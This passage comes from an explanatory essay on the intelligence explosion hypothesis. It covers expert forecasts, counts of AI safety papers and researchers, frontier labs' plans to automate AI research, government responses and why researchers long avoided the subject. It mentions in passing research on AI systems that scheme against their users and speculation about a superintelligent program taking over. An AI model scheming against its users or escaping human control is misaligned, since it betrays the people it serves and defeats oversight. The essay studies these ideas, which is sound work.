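One of these contradictions bears directly on the intelligence explosion. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people within 45 years. But their median estimates for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on the region. AI research consists of tasks, so the two forecasts can't both be right. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine machines doing everything in the abstract than doing their own job. Whatever the reason, many participants probably hadn't connected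 human-level AI with the automation of AI research, although the explosion argument depends on that connection.

The most extreme example comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked members of the public about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the two results differed by a factor of 750,000, which is enough to turn 5% into 1 in 15 million.

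AI Impacts replies that researchers are used to working with numbers, and that someone who meant a tiny probability would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also asks about important subjects in several ways and reports the differences. Four versions of the question about extinction gave medians of 5% or 10%. The three questions about an intelligence explosion are about different events, so it is unknown how much their medians would change with other wording.

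Another criticism is that expertise in AI isn't expertise in forecasting. Grace accepts this and treats the numbers as rough guesses, but argues that governments have to rely on somebody's guesses when they decide what to do about AI. She adds that the surveys disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, even if every forecast turns out to be wrong. The surveys also show that researchers as a group don't regard an intelligence explosion as absurd, though the answers can't establish how likely one is.

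### Since AI began to do AI research

The AI Impacts results are old for such a fast-changing field. In October 2023, participants' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years. Today's agents already complete many shorter research tasks, so the first half of the argument is much less hypothetical than it was. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote about the method in October 2025. Those answers, too, will predate most of the evidence that AI is speeding up research.

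More recent projects have mostly surveyed small, selected groups. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a pilot study with 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events (METR, 2025). Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. With only 8 specialists, the pilot is very weak evidence of opinion in the field, but its question is useful because it links a forecast to measurable things. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed with AI mostly assisting people, which suggests that much of a threefold speed-up could come before AI matches the best researchers.

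The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. One of its early questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario 28%. Gizmodo and other news outlets repeated the result as a plain probability, and Gizmodo contrasted it with the predictions of technology executives.

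Panel members had actually predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that reality was closest to each scenario. Suppose every member is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid. The average answer is 23%, although nobody thinks the rapid scenario will happen. The average is also 23% if every member sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will call progress rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. We can't tell these cases apart from the average alone. Reality could also be closest to the rapid scenario without matching most of its details.

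The critics were right, and the institute reworded its report to describe the 23% as a predicted share of the panel. Because the rapid scenario comes close to describing an intelligence explosion, the original wording seemed to provide a recent probability from a broad group of experts. The older surveys lack such a probability, and the corrected figure doesn't provide one either.

The Forecasting Research Institute has reported on two later LEAP waves that returned to the subject. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a wave from April and May 2026 that asked again about timelines and a rapid progress scenario. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the next wave, from May and June, which asked about harms such as cybercrime and how rapid progress would affect them. Such forecasts can go out of date almost immediately. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters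 Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the set soon after the survey closed.

A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders is more recent than any of the large surveys, but it is useful mainly as a contrast. Its participants lead work on the risks of advanced AI, whereas only about a tenth of the researchers in the 2023 survey called the impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. The choice of group can change the answer greatly even among people who know AI well. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, respondents at the conferences devoted to general AI put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years at 90%, while the field's most cited authors put it at 50%.

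## How large is the group that studies superintelligence, and where does it work?

Nobody has counted the people who study superintelligence. Existing counts cover AI safety, a much wider field that includes most work on making AI systems reliable and keeping them from causing harm. AI safety made up 8.3% of the papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2026, and about 1,100 people worked on it full-time in 2025. Research on whether an intelligence explosion could happen is a very small part of the field, with perhaps 40 to 70 people at specialised organisations. However, these counts leave out most of the thousands of researchers at frontier labs, which now openly aim to automate AI research.

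### Counting papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO's later tables, covering 2019 to 2024, imply roughly 56,000 safety articles out of 1.85 million, or 3%, though some of the rise may come from changes to ETO's database. The share is about 4.5% for authors in the United States and 1.5% for authors in China. By comparison, about 10% of AI research concerns medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

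Very little of this research is about superintelligence. ETO's *How we define AI safety* counts any research focused on getting AI systems to do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects. This includes papers on racial bias in credit scoring and on whether image recognition systems can handle blurred pictures. The company table in ETO's *AI safety* shows how wide the category is. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is among the ten companies with the most articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

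ETO's definition also leaves out much of the writing on superintelligence. It ordinarily excludes research agendas and polls of researchers, and most public policy work is unlikely to qualify. AI Impacts' surveys wouldn't count, and Chan and colleagues' paper might not either. The share of research that deals with superintelligence could therefore be higher than 3%.

Two newer counts use narrower definitions and cover only conferences, where AI researchers publish most of their important work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICML, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It used a language model to separate safety papers from those on related subjects, such as fairness, based on their titles and abstracts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers a wider set of conferences.

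| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Share of accepted papers | Share in *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – |

The two counts agree closely, so the growth is unlikely to be an artifact of one classifier. Safety papers were almost absent from these conferences in 2019 and made up about one in twelve accepted papers by 2026.

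Most of these papers are about current systems. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the first count, 657 are about interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network, and 457 are about training models to behave as people want. Only 8 are about strategy and forecasting, the category that would presumably include a paper on whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Those 8 make up about one in 7,000 of all papers at the three conferences over eight years.

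The figure of 8 probably understates how much conference research bears on superintelligence, because a paper about getting AI to do AI research would probably count as work on general capabilities. For example, ICML accepted a paper in 2026 that tests whether AI agents can carry out the later stages of training a language model by themselves. Automating that work is part of the feedback loop, whether or not the researchers think about superintelligence.

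Much of the field's writing never reaches a conference, and many researchers instead post their results on online forums such as LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very slow for work on the newest models. Frontier labs also hold work back. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

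Sceptics are even harder to find by counting papers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publications argue systematically against the warnings of people such as Hinton and Bostrom. Critics mostly argue in interviews, blog posts and podcasts. Researchers who think an intelligence explosion is nonsense have little reason to write papers about it, so the published literature may make the idea look more widely accepted than it is.

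### Counting people and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on related policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author estimated a total of 400 for 2022. The author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he or she calls an intuitive guess.

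The guesses may well be too low. They include only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and readers questioned both figures. One reader noticed that the author kept raising the estimates for past years, and suggested that the true current numbers might be 50% to 100% higher than the estimates. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers instead of 600.

Even the higher figure of 1,200 safety researchers is small compared with the AI workforce. CSET estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States alone were developing AI systems in March 2026. If all the safety researchers lived there, they would make up about one in 430 of those workers.

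A much smaller group studies the intelligence explosion itself. The published list of organisations gives a rough estimate of 72 people, with 31 at METR, 25 at Epoch AI, 8 at Forethought, 5 at the AI Futures Project and 3 at AI Impacts. Much of the evidence about the hypothesis comes from these five organisations, although Epoch AI and METR also do a lot of other work. The estimate leaves out professors and lab employees who study the subject part-time, and several of the organisations have probably grown since the list was published.

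The count of people and the count of papers seem to cover different groups of researchers. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three main conferences had a known connection to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The search missed some connections, but most of the recent growth evidently came from researchers outside the dedicated organisations, who presumably also work on other subjects.

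Funding is more concentrated than authorship. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving. At the three conferences, 120 safety papers acknowledge Coefficient Giving, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic fund, but those 120 are only about 5% of the safety papers there. It may therefore have a lot of influence over the specialised organisations but little over everyone else who publishes on safety.

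### Who writes papers with whom

A small group can still have close ties to the rest of its field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for such ties by examining who writes papers together. They compared AI safety with AI ethics, which covers topics such as bias, privacy and accountability.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. Papers with only safety terms counted as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They classified authors the same way and linked any two who had written a paper together. They included only the 4,564 people with at least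 two papers.

They found that 83.1% of the collaborations were between people in the same community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two communities counts against each community's separate figure but only once in the overall one. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to community, only about half of the collaborations would have been within a single community.

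The separation is real, but less clean than the 83.1% figure makes it look. Just over half of the authors in the network were mixed, using terms from both lists in their papers. The three percentages are exactly consistent with there being only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each one to the nearer side. If they left the mixed authors out, the 83.1% describes less than half of the network.

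Their other results are weaker. They conclude that contact between the communities depends on a few well-connected people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two sides. But the figure was 52.9% when they shuffled the community labels at random, and most networks depend heavily on a few well-connected members. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of cross-community pairs, less than the 21.5% expected by chance but more than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers.

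The study can't show whether safety researchers are isolated from mainstream AI, because it compares them only with ethics researchers, and both groups are small parts of the field. Its printed list of safety terms includes "explainability" and "testing" as well as "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but not "superintelligence" or "recursive self-improvement", so many of the people it classifies as safety researchers may never have written about an intelligence explosion.

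### A close-knit core

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe the dedicated part of the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They trace its origins to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future.

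Ahmed's team looked at online forums, career advice, forecasting platforms, research papers and prize competitions. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from people who post there, and later publish research on the same site. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out the team's main concerns: the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has a large influence on policy for its size, and could end up with everyone thinking alike.

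Transformer cites METR as an example of how close the ties are. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI and now leads safety work at the US government's AI testing centre. METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier labs. These ties don't make METR's findings wrong, and people who have worked inside a lab are probably better at judging what goes on there. But outsiders have good reason to want the same measurements from somebody without such ties, particularly when the labs keep much of the evidence secret.

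The description of the field as a small circle of friends fits the field of a few years ago better than the field as a whole today. Safety papers at the three main conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 999 in 2026, too many for such a small group to have written. The core of the field has also become more popular. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

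Ross Graham's *Discourse analysis of academic debate of ethics for AGI*, published in *AI & Society*, compared writing on the ethics of artificial general intelligence by authors from technical subjects, such as computer science, and authors from philosophy and related disciplines. Both groups thought the main ethical task was to reduce existential risk. The technical authors preferred to leave the governance of AGI to experts, while the philosophers favoured democratic control and were more doubtful about predictions. Academics who don't take AGI seriously rarely write about its ethics, which makes the agreement on existential risk less surprising. The study shows that academics in the debate came from several disciplines and disagreed about important questions.

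### Frontier labs

About 90 of the 600 technical safety researchers on the 2025 list worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Universities had about 130 and the UK government's AI Security Institute had 50. Most of the others worked at non-profits and small companies. Frontier labs therefore employ a modest share of the field, but they also matter because they are trying to build the feedback loop that Good described.

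Chan and colleagues write that frontier companies aim to automate AI research and development, and cite an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist and a report by Anthropic as evidence. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards the same goal. A laboratory called Safe Superintelligence opened in 2024, and Meta has a superintelligence division.

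According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

Outsiders are no longer the only people who discuss machines that improve machines. The largest group working on the subject is probably mainstream AI researchers at a few companies, whose job is to build such machines. A company can automate research without expecting an intelligence explosion, though. It may just want to get more done for the same money, and announcing an ambitious goal also helps attract investors.

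### Universities and conferences

Interest in superintelligence kept growing after two of the organisations that did most to sustain it before 2014 stopped researching the subject. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and MIRI wound down its technical research that year and turned to advocacy.

Leading scientific journals now publish work on superintelligence. In March 2026, *Science* published "Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion" by the sociologist James Evans, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. That month, *Nature* published a paper on an AI system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote up the results. One of the system's papers passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, though Chan and colleagues caution that workshops can have somewhat lower standards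 than the main programme.

ICML's 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement is decent evidence that the topic has become respectable, because conference organisers choose among competing proposals. It is weaker evidence of wide interest, because a large conference hosts dozens of workshops and a few enthusiasts can organise one.

Many academics who want to work on the newest models feel they have to leave for industry. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far beyond any university's budget. Academics can still study the theory, test models that others have released, or measure how well AI agents do research. But unless a frontier lab gives them access, they can't observe the most important evidence, which is how much AI speeds up work inside the lab.

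### Economics

Economists have done most of the recent mathematical work on the subject. They already had tools for studying how research produces growth, so they didn't need to agree on what intelligence is before asking whether AI would speed up its own progress.

The literature is new, and a small number of people wrote most of it. Chan and colleagues cite five papers from 2025 and 2026 that model or estimate parts of the feedback loop. The five papers have thirteen authors in total. Parker Whitfill worked on three of them, and Basil Halperin, Philip Trammell and Cheryl Wu worked on two each. Two of the thirteen, Tom Davidson of Forethought and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Anthropic, also co-wrote Chan's paper. Chan and colleagues thank three more of the thirteen for their comments.

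New specialities often start like this, and the group also produces evidence against the hypothesis. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which a shortage of computing power prevents an explosion, is among the strongest. Still, the overlap makes five papers weaker evidence than five independent studies would be. Several rely on the same basic growth equation and the same scarce data, so a mistake in either would affect all of those papers. The wider profession has contributed the underlying theory and the evidence that ideas get harder to find, but has done much less to check how well both apply to AI.

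### Governments

Governments now discuss superintelligence too. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

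US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and would pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in *Reason* magazine in November, objected that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

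Two members of Congress can introduce a bill without much support, and most bills fail, so this one is weak evidence of how many politicians expect superintelligence. Politicians can also worry about powerful AI without having heard of Good's argument. Casar's narrower proposal is more informative because it targets the feedback loop itself.

Governments still know little about what happens inside the labs. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what the companies should measure. On the 2025 list of organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the European AI Office together had about 135 staff working on AI safety and its regulation. The three bodies have many other duties, and probably only a few of these staff study how fast AI is improving itself.

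### Twenty-two prominent authors

The clearest sign of change is the author list of Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, highlighted the Turing Award winners and senior company figures on it. Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, have all won the award. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Of the 22 authors, 13 list a university, 3 list only a company, and the other 6 work at think tanks and similar organisations.

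In 2009, Horvitz co-chaired the AAAI panel that doubted an intelligence explosion would happen. In 2026, he co-signed a paper that calls preparing for one an urgent priority. The panel was the field's official review of the subject, so his signature makes it hard to argue that the subject is still fringe.

The paper claims less than its title might suggest. It argues that an explosion is possible and that the stakes justify preparing for it, but repeatedly describes the evidence as preliminary. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could sign it without contradiction, so the signatures don't show how likely any of the 22 signatories think an explosion is.

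They also don't show what other researchers think. Nobody outside the project knows how many people declined to sign, and those who disagreed had no reason to add their names. More than 20,000 people have written a safety or ethics paper for the conferences that Roytburg and Miller studied, and the whole field of AI is many times larger. The survey results, in which more researchers doubted the explosion argument than accepted it, are much better evidence of general opinion, even though they are three years old.

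Fame is also a poor guide to who is right about this question. Hinton and Barto know a great deal about how neural networks learn, but they can't work out from that how quickly research gets harder or whether laboratories will run short of computing power. Pachocki and Clark can see private evidence on these matters, but they work for companies that benefit when people believe AI is about to become far more powerful.

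## Why did most researchers keep their distance, and does that count against the hypothesis?

Most AI researchers avoided the topic of an intelligence explosion for reasons that had little to do with whether it would happen. Earlier predictions about AI had failed, working on the subject could harm a career, and until recently nobody could test the idea. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Objections from people who have studied the argument count for more, but anyone can check them without relying on the critics' authority.

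### What 25 researchers said in private

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster AI progress would make every other risk from AI worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that regulators and other institutions would fall behind. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

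Researchers can take the risk of explosive growth seriously without expecting it to happen, and 16 participants gave technical reasons for doubting it. Eleven mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

Many participants expected labs to keep their best research systems for their own use. Field and colleagues count them differently in two places, giving 17 of 25 in their summary but only half of the 20 with a clear view in their results. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them. Those who disliked the idea often preferred rules requiring companies to report what they were doing.

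The clearest division was between frontier labs and universities. Everyone at a frontier lab said recursive self-improvement was regularly discussed at work, and some said their leaders encouraged this. Most people at the labs thought steady improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often thought it would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem. Another said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor in China said that people there were sceptical too, and that Chinese companies cared mostly about making money from applications.

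These interviews can't show what the field as a whole believes, because Field and colleagues recruited in ways that favour people who already work on the subject or know somebody who does. They found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made at MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, which also paid for the study. In University College London's much larger survey, by contrast, only about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry.

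Field and colleagues looked for critics and asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. That helps collect a wide range of reasons, but it can't show how common each one is, and they make no claim about a consensus. The division between labs and universities is also tentative, since it comes from comparing seven people with nine.

### Failed promises and damaged reputations

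AI researchers have good reason to distrust bold predictions. Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists many that failed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That same year, Good wrote that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. The website collects only failures, so it can't show how often such predictions fail, but a researcher who remembered a few of these could reasonably ignore a new one.

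However, these predictions were about when machines would match or surpass people. Good's argument is about what would happen after that, so a wrong date doesn't refute it. If failed promises were the main reason for doubting the argument, researchers should have found it more convincing as AI improved, but their answers to AI Impacts' surveys hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. So failed promises explain why researchers avoided the subject better than they explain why so many doubt the argument.

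Reputation mattered too. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the interviews, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered people who worked on existential risk from AI "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Much of the early writing appeared on the forum LessWrong, next to posts about transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human beings. Krueger wrote that some established academics thought the forum's users were very confident but knew very little.

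There is less evidence that researchers feared for their funding. One participant told Field and colleagues that academics felt unable to discuss the subject in case they lost funding, but this person worked at a frontier lab and was describing other people's workplaces. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have little interest in funding research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI act according to human values. That could keep academics away from the subject even if none of them feared losing funding.

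If fear kept researchers quiet, more of them should support the idea in a survey than in public, and this seems to be true. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 29% of respondents found the explosion argument likely to be broadly correct, and far fewer than 29% of researchers have ever written in its favour. But 47% of respondents found it unlikely, and they had no obvious reason to hide their views in a questionnaire. Fear can explain why some believers said nothing, but not why so many other researchers doubted the argument.

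### Nothing to test, and little reading

AI researchers usually make progress by showing that a method beats earlier ones on some test. For most of the hypothesis's history there was nothing to test, because no AI system could do enough AI research to have a measurable effect. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) complains that Bostrom described how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. Grba calls speculation about advanced AI vague and full of unfounded assertions. That is too harsh a description of the whole literature, which now includes growth models and estimates of their inputs. But in 2014, a researcher who ran experiments would have found little to do with the idea.

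Interest in the subject grew once AI systems could do some research and people could measure how much. This fits the explanation, but ChatGPT and a great deal of new funding arrived at around the same time and may also have increased interest.

Researchers may also have kept their distance because they had never come across the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggested that experts' scepticism might come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. In its survey, 21% of experts knew the idea of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's summary overstates this unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had heard of the idea.

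People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Part of this effect may have come from safety researchers, who made up about a tenth of the sample and who both know the terms and worry more.

Field also ran an experiment that tests the explanation more directly. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention such risks. Participants' opinions barely changed whichever text they read, and the small shifts towards concern could have been chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and a five-minute reading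 is a weak test, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read the arguments, and Thorstad and Chollet reject the arguments despite knowing them well.

### The charge of distraction

Some researchers who know the arguments think the subject already gets too much attention. Three university researchers in Montreal and a Google vice president made this case in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues). They argue that governments can pass only so many laws and academics can study only so many problems, so if extinction from AI becomes a global priority, less effort will go into addressing surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

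Richards and colleagues think extinction caused by a superintelligent AI is possible but extremely unlikely. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, and could do without them only if the economy were fully automated. People could intervene at each step towards that. They compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so this reasoning would put extinction ahead of every ordinary problem.

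The comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is tiny. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, which is worth taking seriously even if the stakes are finite. The point about the economy is stronger, but it counts against extinction much more than against an intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion could take place in existing data centres that people continued to run. One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, later co-wrote the 2026 *Science* article on agentic AI and "the next intelligence explosion", so he evidently thought at least part of the subject was worth his time.

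Other critics add that companies benefit from talk of catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. The editorial also argued that such talk encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a few technology executives dominate the discussion. An article in *Undark* suggests that it costs companies far less to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm their products do now.

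*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies to each of these claims. ChatGPT's success explains the rise in investment more simply than talk of extinction does. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that warns of extinction invites regulation. Politicians have also continued to deal with present harms. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the replies, most of which are convincing.

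The comparison with tobacco is the weakest. Transformer describes how AI companies warn that powerful models could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build them first. A company can profit from warning about a danger if it also claims to offer the best protection against it, an option tobacco companies did not have.

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the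 second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce this.

So members of the public can worry about two things at once. But critics mostly worry about legislators, funders and researchers, whose time and budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't answer questions about funding and regulatory attention. Nobody has settled whether a grant for work on superintelligence usually replaces one for work on bias.

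People with very different aims call AGI a distraction. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong. AI ethicists, who want stricter rules, also often call AGI a distraction.

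The distraction critique gives an informed researcher a reason to work on something else, but it has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Someone could expect one in 2060 and still think biased software matters more today.

### Why other researchers took it up

The people who do discuss the hypothesis also have motives unrelated to its truth. Some participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier labs. This could make opinion at the labs very different from opinion elsewhere, even if working there taught nobody anything new about the hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 researchers expect an explosion. If 10% of those 300 join the labs, but only 2% of the other 700 do, the labs get 30 believers and 14 doubters. Believers then make up 68% of the researchers at the labs, compared with 30% of the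 field.

Experience inside a lab may also change people's minds for good reasons. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people there had repeatedly seen arguments for slower progress turn out to be false. Separating the effect of experience from that of selection would require asking researchers for their views before they joined a lab and again a few years later.

Selection affects safety organisations too. Most of them depend on donors who already worry about transformative AI, and these donors also support MATS, which paid for the interviews. Transformer quotes critics who fear "groupthink" because a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers on AI systems that scheme against their users. The donors' money probably affects which questions people study more than which answers they reach, since people who study the feedback loop, such as Whitfill and Wu,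 have also produced evidence against an explosion.

Companies have a reason to make bold claims. Sceptical participants told Field and colleagues that labs answer to investors instead of reviewers, which encourages exaggeration. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company approved claims about how good AI would become much more quickly than claims about its drawbacks. A lab's prediction of an automated researcher therefore deserves less weight than the same prediction from someone with nothing to sell. Evidence from inside the lab, such as how long a task took with and without AI, is still useful if outsiders can check it, even though the company benefits from it.

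### What silence proves

Silence counts against a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis true. Bayes's theorem makes this precise. If H is the hypothesis and S is the fact that most researchers ignore it, then:

P(H given S) = P(S given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(S given H) × P(H) + P(S given not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, so that it is true in 30 of 100 possible worlds. Suppose also that researchers would ignore the subject in 80% of worlds whether or not it is true. They are then silent in 24 of the 30 worlds where it is true and 56 of the 70 where it is false. The hypothesis is true in 24 of those 80 silent worlds, which is still 30%, so in this example the researchers' silence is not evidence either way.

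The table shows how other observations would change the 30%.

| What we observe | How likely if the hypothesis is true | How likely if it is false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most researchers ignore the subject | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| The same, but a few more would have noticed if it were true | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| Most researchers study it carefully and reject it | 20% | 60% | 13% |
| Lab staff discuss it constantly | 95% | 80% | 34% |

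The first two rows best describe the field before about 2020. A researcher working on speech recognition in 1995 had the same reasons to ignore the intelligence explosion whether it was going to happen in 2030 or never, because the programs of the time provided no evidence either way.

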